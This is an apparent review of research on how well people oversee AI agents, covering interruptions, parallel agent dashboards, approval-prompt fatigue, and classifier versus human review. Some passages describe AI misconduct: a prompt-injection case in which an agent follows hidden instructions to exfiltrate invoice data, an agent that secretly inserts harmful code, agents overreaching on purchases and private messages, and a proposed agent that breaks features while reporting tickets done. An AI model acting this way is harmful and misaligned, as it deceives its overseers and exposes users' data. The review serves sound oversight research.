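The complacency result is the most likely to carry over to AI agents. It depends on people having other work to do, which is at least as true of a developer running three agent sessions as of a student in a simulator. The thresholds and detection rates are much less likely to carry over, because they depend on how visible and frequent the failures were. Researchers could get more relevant figures by planting errors in an agent's code and plans, but they could only measure how well reviewers catch the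 kinds of error they had thought to plant.

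## Experiments with AI assistants that speak up, cause waits or run in parallel

Recent experiments have used real AI assistants instead of gauges and simulated robots, and many of the participants were programmers. The researchers measured how much people got done, how they felt and where they spent their time, so the results are better evidence about the harm interruptions cause than about whether people notice an assistant's mistakes.

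### Assistants that offer help unasked

An assistant that offers help unasked needs a way to decide when to interrupt. Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, built one for a code editor, using a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and rules based on older research into the timing of interruptions. The assistant could step in when a programmer was idle for 30 seconds, finished a block of code, ran the program, pasted several lines, wrote a comment, or kept some code selected for 15 seconds. The model then chose whether to send a message, edit the code or do nothing.

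Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small programs, with up to 30 minutes for each, using a different version of the assistant each time. One version responded only to requests, and another also stepped in unasked. The third did both, showed what it was doing with its own cursor and a status bubble, and could attach conversations to particular lines of code.

The assistant stepped in 398 times. Students used 53% of these interventions, for example by replying or adapting the code, and ignored or didn't notice 35%. The other 12% were disruptions, in which a student turned to the intervention, found it unhelpful and dismissed or undid it. The true share of disruptions is probably higher, because this definition leaves out cases where a student glanced at a message, lost her train of thought and carried on.

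Interventions worked best when the student had just finished something. Students engaged with 73% of interventions after pasting several lines and 67% after running the program. But they ignored about half of the messages sent when they finished a block of code, many of which only acknowledged the code and asked whether they needed help. The idle-time rule also worked badly. It was based on the assumption that students who had stopped typing had attention to spare, but they said they were often thinking hard.

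Pu and colleagues report that the most disruptions, 18, happened while students were writing code they had already planned, but that stage also had the most exchanges with the assistant. By their figures, about 5% of exchanges at that stage were disruptions, compared with 1.5% during debugging and about 11% during planning, examining existing code and tidying it up combined. If this holds more widely, an overseer reading an agent's code may be easier to disrupt than one writing her own. But the researchers don't report separate numbers for reading, and the 11% comes from only 32 disruptions.

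The students took just under 17 minutes per program on average, with no significant difference between the versions. On a seven-point scale, they rated disruption at 1.6 with the version that waited for requests, 4.6 with the one that stepped in without being asked, and 3.8 with the one that also showed what it was doing. According to the paper's abstract, these visible signs reduced disruption, but the difference between the last two ratings was not statistically significant.

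The paper's main evidence of greater efficiency is that students spent about 19 seconds on each response when the assistant stepped in unasked, compared with 34.5 seconds when it didn't. The help may have been better timed and easier to understand, or the students may have read it less carefully. One student noticed "paying less attention to what exactly was being written", and half the students moved from writing code to observing and reviewing it. Faster reading could be a warning sign in someone whose job is to catch mistakes.

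### How often an assistant should speak up

In *Need Help?* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues had 65 students program for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one that also made suggestions. Both used GPT-4o. Each suggestion appeared in the chat panel as a one-line summary, which the student could open, copy or ignore. The second assistant held back suggestions while the student was typing, but offered help at once if the student ran the program and it failed. The researchers tested three versions of it.

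| Version | Minimum gap between suggestions | Suggestions at a time | Increase in share of tests passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20 seconds | 3 | 18% | 90% |
| Standard, with a preview of each change in the code | 20 seconds | 3 | 12% | 80% |
| Frequent | 5 seconds | 5 | 12% | 47% |

All three versions increased output, including the frequent one, which many students found distracting, so a company judging by output alone would have kept it. Students opened more suggestions per task with the frequent version than with the standard one (9.5 vs. 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 vs. 3.1). These differences were not statistically significant, though they fit the complaint that the suggestions drew attention without being very useful.

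The proactive assistants may have raised output because they could see the students' code, rather than because they spoke up. The ordinary chat assistant couldn't see the code, and several students gave this as the reason they preferred the proactive ones. A fairer comparison would use an assistant that can see the code but waits for a request. Pu and colleagues came closer to this by using the same model with the same instructions in every version. They found no difference in speed, but with 18 students they could have missed a modest one.

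The students who disliked the suggestions complained that they were irrelevant. None mentioned that the suggestions might be wrong, although a tutorial had warned the students to check. Chen and colleagues think the limited scope of the tasks may explain this. The students clicked "accept" on 69 suggestions and "delete" on 6. Accepting a suggestion only added it to the conversation for the student to ask about, so the 92% acceptance rate doesn't show how many bad suggestions got into the code.

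*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) is a field study in which 15 professional developers spent five days of ordinary work with an assistant that suggested improvements to the quality of their code. The assistant intervened 229 times, or about three times per developer per day. The students in the GPT-4 experiment received at least seven interventions in an average task of 17 minutes, so their ratings of disruption probably exaggerate the burden of a single assistant that intervenes this rarely. Those ratings may be a better guide for a developer with several agents that all ask questions.

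### What people do while an agent works

When an agent works for a few minutes without needing anything, its user has to decide what to do in the meantime. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined these waits through interviews with 12 engineers, designers and researchers who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors, and one had stopped an agent that was searching the wrong folder. But most found the agent's running record of its reasoning hard to follow, and one said she "basically" trusted the agent because she couldn't evaluate what it was doing. Eleven also switched to other work, and seven turned to their phones or social media. Participants found it hard to plan for a wait that might last seconds or much longer.

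The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel that sits beside the conversation with the agent. A second AI model reads the agent's work as it progresses and lists decisions the agent has made without instructions from the user. It also suggests directions to explore. The user can ask Sidecar questions and draft her next request there, but Sidecar can't change the agent's work.

Sixteen people each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without. Half built small web tools, and half generated short videos. The typical wait was a little over a minute in both conditions. Participants spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. They left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar and 7 of 63 with it. With Sidecar, the median rating for "my attention drifted away from the task while waiting" fell from 6 to 3 on a seven-point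 scale, but the rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5.

Sidecar clearly kept people on the page, but the evidence that it made their attention less fragmented is weaker. That evidence consists of one survey question about drifting attention and the browser logs. The logs can't detect phone use, and one participant described using her phone while staying on the page so that she could keep an eye on the agent. Sidecar also gave participants more to read, and many said they paid more attention to it than to the code in the main conversation. One said that new suggestions kept arriving while he was still following up the previous ones. The panel and the agent's output probably compete for attention because both are text. Sidecar may have replaced some switching between tasks with switching within one task.

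The extra mental effort isn't necessarily bad. Participants welcomed having to think about the problem. One participant shopped for a gift while waiting without Sidecar, which takes less effort than careful checking. But participants also spent effort working out how each suggestion related to the agent's work, and one felt that she was deciding small and big things at the same time.

Six participants said Sidecar helped them discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still working, as an overseer needs to, and one saw this as a way to stop a bad run early. However, the median rating for "I noticed choices the AI made that I had not asked for" rose only from 5 to 6. Neither this increase nor the half-point rise in understanding what the AI was doing was statistically significant. Participants also could not know which choices they had missed when they gave these ratings.

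Sidecar surfaced 54 decisions, and the researchers don't report how many important ones it left out. A designer with no coding background got decisions about an algorithm when she wanted to know why the agent had chosen a font. A person who reads the list instead of the code is relying on the second model to pick out the important decisions. Unlike Dixon's students, who knew what kind of error to expect from their aid, Sidecar's users had no guidance on how much to check.

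### Would a countdown help?

Participants in the Sidecar study repeatedly wished they knew how long a wait would last. Pu and colleagues tried using a language model to predict this from the early part of each run, but its predictions were too inaccurate to use and tended to overestimate the wait. The researchers suspect that agents are hard to predict because they branch and backtrack as they work.

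Even an accurate timer may affect people's mood more than their work. When Tan and Nov made people wait partway through a set of counting questions, the type of timer affected their frustration but had no measurable effect on their later performance. The difference in frustration was also small, with an average rating of 31 out of 100 for people who saw the time remaining and 24 for those who saw the time elapsed.

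Longer waits had mixed effects, which might also apply to an overseer. People felt less time pressure after a 60-second wait than after a shorter one, and some described the wait as a rest. But the share who said it had broken their concentration rose from under 2% after 10 seconds to nearly 8% after 60. Overall, about a third of those who described the wait's influence said it had none, and a quarter said it had helped them get ready for the next part.

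Tan and Nov found that performance didn't change, but they excluded 165 of their 600 recruits for answering fewer than 80% of the questions. If waiting made some people slow down or give up, this rule would have removed the people it harmed most. The task also had no AI system, so nothing happened during the wait that participants needed to check. Tan and Nov advise against precise countdowns when a system can't predict the delay, and most agents can't.

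### Several agents at once

The developers Long and colleagues interviewed started more agents while they waited. The researchers built a dashboard, ParallelPilot, for this way of working. Its planning screen warns when two tickets (requests for a change to the program) would alter the same file. A log records and summarizes each session. A status screen shows which agents are working, which have finished and which need an answer.

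In a test of ParallelPilot, 16 developers worked on two small, partly built apps, one for dating and one for shopping. Each app came with six tickets, and developers had 20 minutes to complete as many as they could. They used ParallelPilot for one app and only GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, for the other. With either setup, they could run as many sessions as they liked.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
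|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Switching sessions disrupted focus (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 (not significant) |
| Success in redirecting agents, self-rated (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 (not significant) |

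The 63% rise in tickets per minute is large, but the developers did not have to review the code or merge it into the main version of the program. The researchers checked only that the code contained changes matching the tickets the developers reported as complete, so a developer who read none of the code could have scored as well as or better than one who read all of it. The result shows how quickly people can get agents through a list of tasks, but the experiment did not measure how many errors they would have caught.

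The pace left little time for review. With ParallelPilot, developers spent about 2.4 minutes per completed ticket, including the time to plan the work and answer the agents' questions. Reading 20 to 40 lines a minute, a developer who did nothing else could get through about 50 to 100 lines in that time.

Review would probably also shrink the advantage. ParallelPilot cut the measured time per ticket from 3.7 minutes to 2.25. If careful review added 5 minutes to each ticket in both conditions, and nothing else moved forward during it, the times would be 8.7 and 7.25 minutes, and the gain in tickets per minute would fall from 63% to about 20%. The real gain would depend on how much the agents got done while the developer was reading.

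The drop in context switching is in developers' own ratings. They ran about one more agent at the peak, so they may have switched as often or more often and minded it less. That would still be a benefit, since a clear status screen should make it easier to return to each session. But feeling less interrupted doesn't show that a developer forgets fewer of her doubts when she moves between sessions.

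Some developers thought the tool made them check less. One said that seeing the plan made her more inclined to keep going than to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work deeply. Two others said that when they had to track sessions by hand, each visit refreshed their memory of what the agent was doing. The memory-for-goals model also predicts that recalling a goal refreshes the memory of it, so a dashboard that spares a developer from recalling what a session is for may leave her less ready to judge it. Asked which condition made the output easier to verify, nine of the 16 developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

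ParallelPilot may have changed how in control developers felt, even though the study of 16 people found no significant change. The reported statistics imply a range from a slight loss of about half a point to a considerable gain of about 1.3 points on the seven-point scale.

### Who took part, and for how long

The people who built these tools also tested them, often on colleagues. Long and colleagues recruited all their participants inside their own company. Most of the Sidecar researchers work at Google DeepMind, and their participants came from an unnamed large technology company, which may well be the same one. Colleagues may be generous to a new tool, or say what they think its designers want to hear. This is more likely to inflate their ratings than to change their logged behaviour, so the 63% gain and the time spent in other tabs are probably more trustworthy than the developers' stated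 preference for ParallelPilot. Employees of AI companies are also unusually familiar with agents, but most participants in the ParallelPilot experiment were fairly new to running several in parallel, so more practised developers might gain less from it.

Each task in these experiments lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Five of the 16 Sidecar participants said novelty was part of their interest, so they might stop reading its suggestions after a month. Long and colleagues point out that developers can remember what each session is doing for 20 minutes, which makes recovering context look easier than it would be over a working day. The experiments were also too short for much fatigue or habituation to develop, and may have been too short for complacency.

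Some of the study's weaknesses would make ParallelPilot look less useful than it is. Six of the eight developers who used it first said that when they later worked without it, they applied what they had learned, for example by asking the agent which tickets would alter the same file. This would have narrowed the difference between the conditions. Fourteen of the 16 developers finished all six tickets with ParallelPilot, so the study could not measure how many more they could have done.

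### No planted errors

None of the papers describes planting errors for participants to find. The assistants presumably made some mistakes of their own. Automated tests would have exposed some of these to the students, but tests only catch the kinds of mistake that someone thought to test for. None of the papers reports how many mistakes participants noticed, so none gives a hit rate or a false alarm rate.

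Long and colleagues cite a separate study that did include deliberate sabotage. More than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted harmful code, and 94% of them failed to detect it. Even when a monitor warned them, 56% accepted the code. Developers who say a dashboard made supervision easier might also have missed such code, and they would not have known to report it in a survey.

Researchers could plant errors in their existing experiments. In the Sidecar experiment, the agent could make one choice that contradicts the user's request. The researchers could then count how many people stop it, and how many reverse harmless choices, with and without the panel. In the ParallelPilot experiment, one agent could break another feature without reporting it and then mark its ticket as finished, and developers would have to approve each change before it counted.

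Such experiments would need more people. If each person encounters one planted error, researchers need about 58 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of telling a hit rate of 50% from one of 75%. Planting several errors per person would reduce that number, but it would probably also inflate the hit rate, as signal detection theory predicts.

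## Experiments in which people approve or refuse a long run of requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest test of how well people answer approval prompts. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

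The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier, the second model that reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused the command about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier did equally well regardless of session length.

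With so many testers, chance had little effect on the overall hit rate, and a repeat with similar people would probably give a rate between 12% and 16%. It is harder to explain why the rate was so low.

### What a person would have added to the classifier

The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Both therefore stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110. Together, a tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the 89% the classifier stopped alone.

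The software developer Willison pointed out on his blog that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through. A human check would be most useful for those 116 commands, but the testers did worse on them than on the rest. If people and the classifier made unrelated mistakes, testers would have caught about 16 of them. They caught 6, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too. A person who sees only the few requests a classifier is unsure about might read them more carefully, but the experiment didn't test this.

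### What Anthropic's figures leave open

Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it was testing its own product against the alternative it wanted to replace. It also gave no examples of the dangerous commands. Months earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had attributed careless approvals to "approval fatigue". These are reasons to be careful with the company's explanation of the counts, though not to doubt the counts themselves.

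Anthropic didn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless prompts. The testers' false alarm rate is the most important missing number, because without it readers can't tell whether the testers became worse at recognising danger as the session went on or only less willing to refuse.

For example, suppose they refused 3% of harmless prompts throughout, the rate at which Claude Code users refuse permission prompts in ordinary use. Their sensitivity, d′, would then have fallen from 0.93 early in the session to 0.24 after 50 prompts, so they would have lost most of their ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. But if their refusal rate for harmless prompts fell from 3% to 0.5% over the same period, d′ would have stayed at 0.93, and only their criterion would have changed.

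Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses. Turan's simulated reviewer, described earlier, catches everything at first and never drops below 20%, but the real testers started at 17%. Even if fatigue caused their whole drop from 17% to 5%, something else must explain why 83% of them approved the command early in the session.

### Repetition over days

Habituation is the usual explanation, and the best evidence for it comes from warnings on phones. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed 102 students for three weeks. Each weekday, the students picked three apps from an experimental app store, installed them on their own Android phones and ranked them. The store showed a list of permissions before each download. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that wanted to delete their photos, charge their credit card, record from the microphone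 at any time or sell their browsing data, and had made them pass a quiz on these rules. The students believed that the store had nothing to do with the researchers, who said they couldn't vouch for its apps.

The students refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% after three weeks. The rate fell to 55% among students whose warning always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warning kept changing its colours, symbols or animation. In the group with the unchanging warning, each warning a student had already seen lowered the odds of refusing the next risky app by about 2.7%. At that rate, the roughly 71 warnings a typical student saw would lower the refusal rate from 89% to 54%.

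This experiment rules out several other explanations. Risky permissions weren't rare, appearing in 2,695 of the 7,248 warnings. The students understood the warnings, and afterwards rated the risky permissions as far more worrying than the safe ones. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, too few to have worn anyone out. They also refused more often after a day or more without warnings, as expected if their habituation had partly worn off.

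But no student was harmed by installing a risky app, and Vance and colleagues acknowledge that some may have learned to ignore the warnings for that reason. This could explain part of the decline in both groups, but not the gap between them, since neither suffered any harm. The analysis covered only the risky apps, so it doesn't show whether the students became less willing to refuse apps in general.

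Vance and colleagues also cite two online experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that resemble Anthropic's. In the 2013 experiment, people answered the same message many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its contents changed. The 2014 experiment varied how often people saw the message, and more frequent exposure cut the share who noticed immediately to about a third. Because the researchers controlled the number of repetitions, this is good evidence that repetition itself makes people stop reading.

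People in the phone experiment got worse even though they saw so few warnings, which is worrying for human oversight. More encouragingly, they still refused more than half of the risky apps after 71 warnings, while the coding testers refused 17% of dangerous commands near the start. The students in the phone experiment had clear instructions about what to refuse, which may explain much of the difference. The testers may also have already been used to clicking through other kinds of messages. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025), in *The Fog of Warnings*, argue that people who learn to dismiss ordinary notifications start dismissing security warnings too.

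### Rare dangers, low stakes and longer sessions

Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people searching for a target in an image miss it much more often when it rarely appears. This *rare-target effect* matters for jobs such as screening luggage for knives, where nearly every bag is harmless. It would also apply to approval prompts if people review them the way they search images.

Each tester in Anthropic's experiment had seen only harmless prompts before the dangerous one. If a reviewer started with no idea how common danger was and learned from what she saw, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance that the next prompt is dangerous at 1 in 10 after 8 harmless prompts and 1 in 50 after 48. For the earlier example of a reviewer with a d′ of 2, that change alone lowers the hit rate of her best strategy from 85% to 58%. Even without getting tired or bored, she would catch fewer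 dangerous prompts as the session went on, because she had correctly adjusted to what she had seen.

A hit rate of 5% is harder to explain by rarity, though, if the commands were as clearly dangerous as Anthropic says. For someone who easily recognises the danger when reading a command (a d′ of 4), the same calculation gives a hit rate of about 95% when 1 prompt in 50 is dangerous, and 85% when it is 1 in 500. So if rarity matters here, it is probably because people who expect nothing dangerous stop reading, not because they read a dangerous command and decide to accept it.

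The testers also had little at stake. They had no code of their own to lose, and they may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. Approving a dangerous command (a miss, in signal detection terms) had almost no consequences for them, while every refusal delayed their task. A developer with a live customer database has much more reason to read each request, so 13.6% may underestimate the share of dangerous commands such a developer would stop. However, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

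Low stakes can explain why the hit rate was poor throughout, but not why it fell, unless testers took some time to realise that nothing was at stake. The rate may also have fallen because the testers who saw 50 prompts differed from those who saw the dangerous command early. Anthropic didn't report assigning the command's position at random. Testers who approve quickly get through more prompts, and some tasks may produce more prompts than others. If quick approvers were more common among those who reached 50 prompts, the hit rate would be lower late in the session even if nobody's attention had changed.

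### Prompts that don't show the danger

A person can also read every word of a prompt and approve something harmful because the prompt leaves out what she needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

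The researchers tested four designs for the approval screen on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per design. Each person judged 6 harmless requests and 6 malicious ones. The first design showed only a short description of the action, and the second added the exact details, such as the recipient and the file. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, which the researchers call a *ledger*, contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

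| Approval screen | Malicious requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Sensitivity (d′) | Median seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 1.26 | 16 |
| Exact details added | 57% | 10% | 1.45 | 23 |
| Instructions and full log added | 68% | 13% | 1.60 | 39 |
| Ledger | 76% | 14% | 1.77 | 33 |

The d′ values are approximate because they come from each group's combined decisions. They suggest that people who saw more of the agent's history became better at telling malicious requests from harmless ones. These people also became more willing to refuse, since they refused harmless requests more often too.

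Most of the gain came from showing people the facts at all. After adjustment, the ledger group's approval rate for malicious requests was 7.9 percentage points lower than the log group's, but this difference could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 malicious requests. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to convey such a chain.

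The volunteers had no other work to do, and half of the requests were malicious, so neither rarity nor interruption can explain why 55% of the malicious requests got through with the short description. This is evidence that the content of the prompt matters, but it is weaker evidence about the coding testers, because their dangerous command was supposed to be obvious from its text. However, a command obvious to the security engineer who chose it may not be obvious to someone else, and Anthropic didn't report asking the testers whether they could recognise it.

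Better screens take longer to read. At the median times in the table, 200 prompts a day would take a developer about 54 minutes with the short description and 111 minutes with the ledger. Nobody has shown that she would still be reading the ledger by the 200th prompt. The volunteers decided only 12 cases in sessions of about 20 minutes, and every statement on the ledger was correct. Hossain and colleagues want future studies to vary how rare violations are and to test whether people notice deliberately wrong summaries.

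### Warnings that arrive during another task

None of these experiments compares the same approvals with and without an interruption. Even the coding testers may not have been interrupted much, since a person running one agent is often just waiting for it when a prompt appears. Anthropic's experiment had no group that only reviewed prompts, so it shows that people review repeated prompts badly, but not that fragmentation is the reason.

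The best comparison is an older study. *More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) trained 24 people to recognise malicious permissions in web browser warnings, and tested them until they made no mistakes. The participants then responded to warnings in a brain scanner under three conditions. In the first, they had to keep a newly memorised seven-digit code in mind while they dealt with the warning. In the second, the warning came after they had recalled the code. In the third, there was no code.

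Participants went against their training and disregarded 22.9% of warnings that arrived while they were holding the code in memory, compared with 8.8% of those that came just afterwards and 7.4% of those that came with no memory task. The same people, trained on the same rules, received all three kinds of warning, so the memory task must explain why the rate about tripled when a warning interrupted it. Unlike most laboratory research on interruptions, this experiment measured the harm to decisions that interrupt another task, and an approval prompt calls for a decision of that kind.

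The scans showed less activity in the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain that helps to recall facts, while people were holding the code in memory. The people whose activity dropped most also disregarded more warnings. The researchers think the memory task made it harder for people to retrieve what they had learned about the permissions. If so, a developer who knows that a command would delete live records might approve it because that knowledge doesn't come to mind while she is still thinking about the frontend.

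The effect is unlikely to be the same size for her. The participants had to keep rehearsing a seven-digit code to remember it, and they had only about seven seconds to answer each warning. She can mark her place in a file and take as long as she likes to answer.

A second experiment tested warnings in a more realistic setting. Jenkins and colleagues worked with Google engineers and recruited 856 people online to watch a short video, describe it and copy a code into another web page. Each person saw a message from the Chrome browser offering to remove unwanted software, and the researchers varied when it appeared. People ignored it 74% to 87% of the time when it interrupted an activity such as typing or watching the video, and 22% to 46% of the time when it came between tasks or during a wait. Vance gives averages of 80% and 36% in *What Does the Brain Tell Us about Usable Security?*

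The lowest rates of ignoring the message, 22% and 24%, came when people were waiting for a page to load or a file to process, much as a user waits for an agent. But the researchers counted people as ignoring the message only if they didn't respond at all, so someone who dismissed it without reading it counted as attentive. People who answered at the quieter moments moved the mouse more slowly and less directly, which the researchers take as a sign of more thought. An approval prompt is harder to ignore because the agent stops until somebody answers. The likely failure with these prompts is a hasty approval, for which the first experiment is better evidence.

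### Does it help to ask less often?

If people approve carelessly because they see too many prompts, sending fewer should help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested two ways of doing this on 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven, which Yan calls *overreach*, went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

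One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model screened the actions in advance, allowed 8 and passed the remaining 10 to the user. A third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for whether the assistant could spend money, send or publish something, delete something, or access private information.

People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. The group with the screening model blocked 53.9%, and the group with their own rules blocked 39.6% (97 of 245).

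The screening model had passed all seven overreach actions to the user, so people in that group still decided on every one. They had 10 prompts instead of 18, 7 of them overreach. If habituation or the rarity of overreach had been important, they should have done better than the group that saw all 18 prompts, but they did not. This is weak evidence against those explanations, because the runs were too short for either effect to develop. The group that saw all 18 prompts spent about 142 seconds on them, or roughly 8 seconds each.

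The rules did worst because most of them left the decision to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they were prompted about 199 of the 245 overreach actions. They approved 133 of these (67%), compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action and 46% in the group with the screening model.

The overall gap can't be explained by the strictest people choosing "never" and leaving only lenient people to answer prompts, because the 39.6% already includes the 31 actions that "never" rules blocked. Yan couldn't establish why people with rules approved more. Perhaps, having written the rules, they assumed that anything that reached them was within the limits. All three groups reported a high sense of control, so the people with the weakest protection didn't realize it was weak.

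Overreach isn't always harmful, which makes the figures harder to interpret. In the group that decided everything, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, though nobody had asked it to. Some users would welcome that call. Excluding it raises the group's blocking rate from 60% to 68%. After random assignment ended, Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group alone. The gap was slightly larger among the people originally assigned at random, but only 16 of them had written rules.

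### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results if researchers change one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What researchers would change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The look of the prompt, and whether there is a break | The hit rate falls more slowly when the look changes, and recovers after a break |
| Rarity | The share of dangerous prompts, with the total number fixed | Hit rate and false alarm rate both rise when danger is more common |
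| Low stakes | A payment that people lose for approving harmful commands or refusing harmless ones | The hit rate rises from the start of the session |
| Prompts hard to understand | A quiz afterwards, with no time limit, on the same commands | People fail to recognise the danger in the quiz too |
| Different people in longer sessions | The position of the dangerous command, chosen at random, in sessions of equal length | The fall from 17% to 5% disappears |
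| Interruption | Whether people have other work while they answer the same prompts | The hit rate is lower for those with other work |

The quiz would be the easiest addition, since researchers could give it to every tester at the end of the session. A tester who approved the command but picks it out in the quiz knew enough to refuse it, so they failed through lack of attention or motivation.

The comparison with uninterrupted reviewers needs more people, but no more than the 1,053 testers Anthropic already had. If half of them had only reviewed prompts while the other half also did the coding task, the experiment would have had a good chance of detecting a difference between 13.6% and 20%. Measuring false alarms would need no extra people, because every session already contains dozens of harmless prompts.

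## Records from hospitals, cockpits, control rooms and security teams

Nurses, doctors, pilots and plant operators have worked among alerts and interruptions for decades, and their mistakes hurt people. Records of their work avoid two weaknesses of the approval experiments, in which participants had little at stake and worked for a short time. However, nobody assigned the interruptions at random, so researchers can see that errors and interruptions occurred together but not whether one caused the other.

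### Nurses interrupted while giving medicines

The best-known field study of interruptions and errors is Westbrook and colleagues (2010), *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors*. Observers watched 98 nurses on six wards of two Sydney teaching hospitals prepare and give 4,271 medicines to 720 patients. The researchers compared the observers' notes with the patients' medication charts, and counted procedural failures, such as a lapse in sterile technique, separately from clinical errors, such as a wrong dose.

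Nurses were interrupted in 53% of cases. Each additional interruption was associated with 12.1% more procedural failures and 12.7% more clinical errors. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruptions and 4.7% with four. Experienced nurses made clinical errors as often as others and had more procedural failures.

People often quote the 12.7% as if errors rose steadily with every interruption. The published counts are less tidy, as the table shows. (The middle column comes from subtracting the uninterrupted cases from the totals.)

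| Share of medicines with at least one | No interruptions | One or more interruptions | Exactly three interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural failure | 69.6% | 78.6% | 84.6% |
| Clinical error | 25.3% | 24.7% | 38.9% |

Interrupted nurses had more procedural failures, but as a group they were no more likely to make a clinical error. The high rate at three interruptions is based on only 175 medicines. The 12.7% figure may reflect several errors on the same medicine, or other factors in the statistical model. Either way, the study is better evidence about repeated interruptions than about a single one.

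Even a clear pattern could mislead, because busy wards have more interruptions and also more errors. Suppose a nurse makes errors with 20% of medicines on quiet shifts and 40% on busy ones, whether or not she is interrupted, and that people interrupt her for 20% of medicines on quiet shifts and 80% on busy ones. If she gives the same number of medicines on each kind of shift, her error rate is 36% for interrupted medicines and 24% for the others. Westbrook and colleagues found that the link with clinical errors did not depend on the hospital or the nurse, which deals with part of this problem but not with how difficult each medicine is to prepare. A medicine that takes ten minutes to prepare gives colleagues more time to interrupt than a tablet does, and gives the nurse more steps to get wrong.

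*Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* reports a controlled experiment in a simulated chemotherapy clinic, where significantly more nurses made errors when interrupted than when not. Of 18 interrupted nurses, 16 made an error in checking the volume of drug in a syringe. This task is unusually close to an overseer's job because the nurse had to verify a quantity, not just carry out a procedure. In *How do interruptions affect clinician performance in healthcare*, Sanderson and Grundgeiger explain that observing a ward is realistic but gives researchers little control, while a laboratory gives them control over less realistic work. The ward study and the simulation agree, so interruptions probably cause some errors in checking medicines, but the size of the effect on an ordinary ward is much less certain.

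Some interruptions prevent harm. If a colleague sees a nurse pick up the wrong syringe and interrupts to say so, an observer would count that interruption like any other. It might even look harmful in the data because it happened next to a mistake. An agent that stops to ask a developer whether it should overwrite a file serves the same purpose. *Working in a minefield* reports that reviews have found little or no evidence that existing ways of reducing interruptions also reduce medication errors or harm, and these helpful interruptions may be one reason.

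### Drug alerts that doctors override

Software for prescribing drugs warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and dangerous combinations, but they can usually override the warnings. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. According to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, the software at two Saudi hospitals produced 4.4 million alerts. Staff overrode 95% of them, and gave no reason for 37.7%.

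An override is often the right decision, because the doctor may know that the patient has tolerated the drug before or may plan to monitor her. In many of the reviewed studies, pharmacists and physicians therefore judged afterward whether overrides were appropriate. The share they considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

An override rate alone doesn't show whether the overrides were appropriate. In a study by Nanji and colleagues, which the review includes, doctors treating outpatients overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients with poor kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones.

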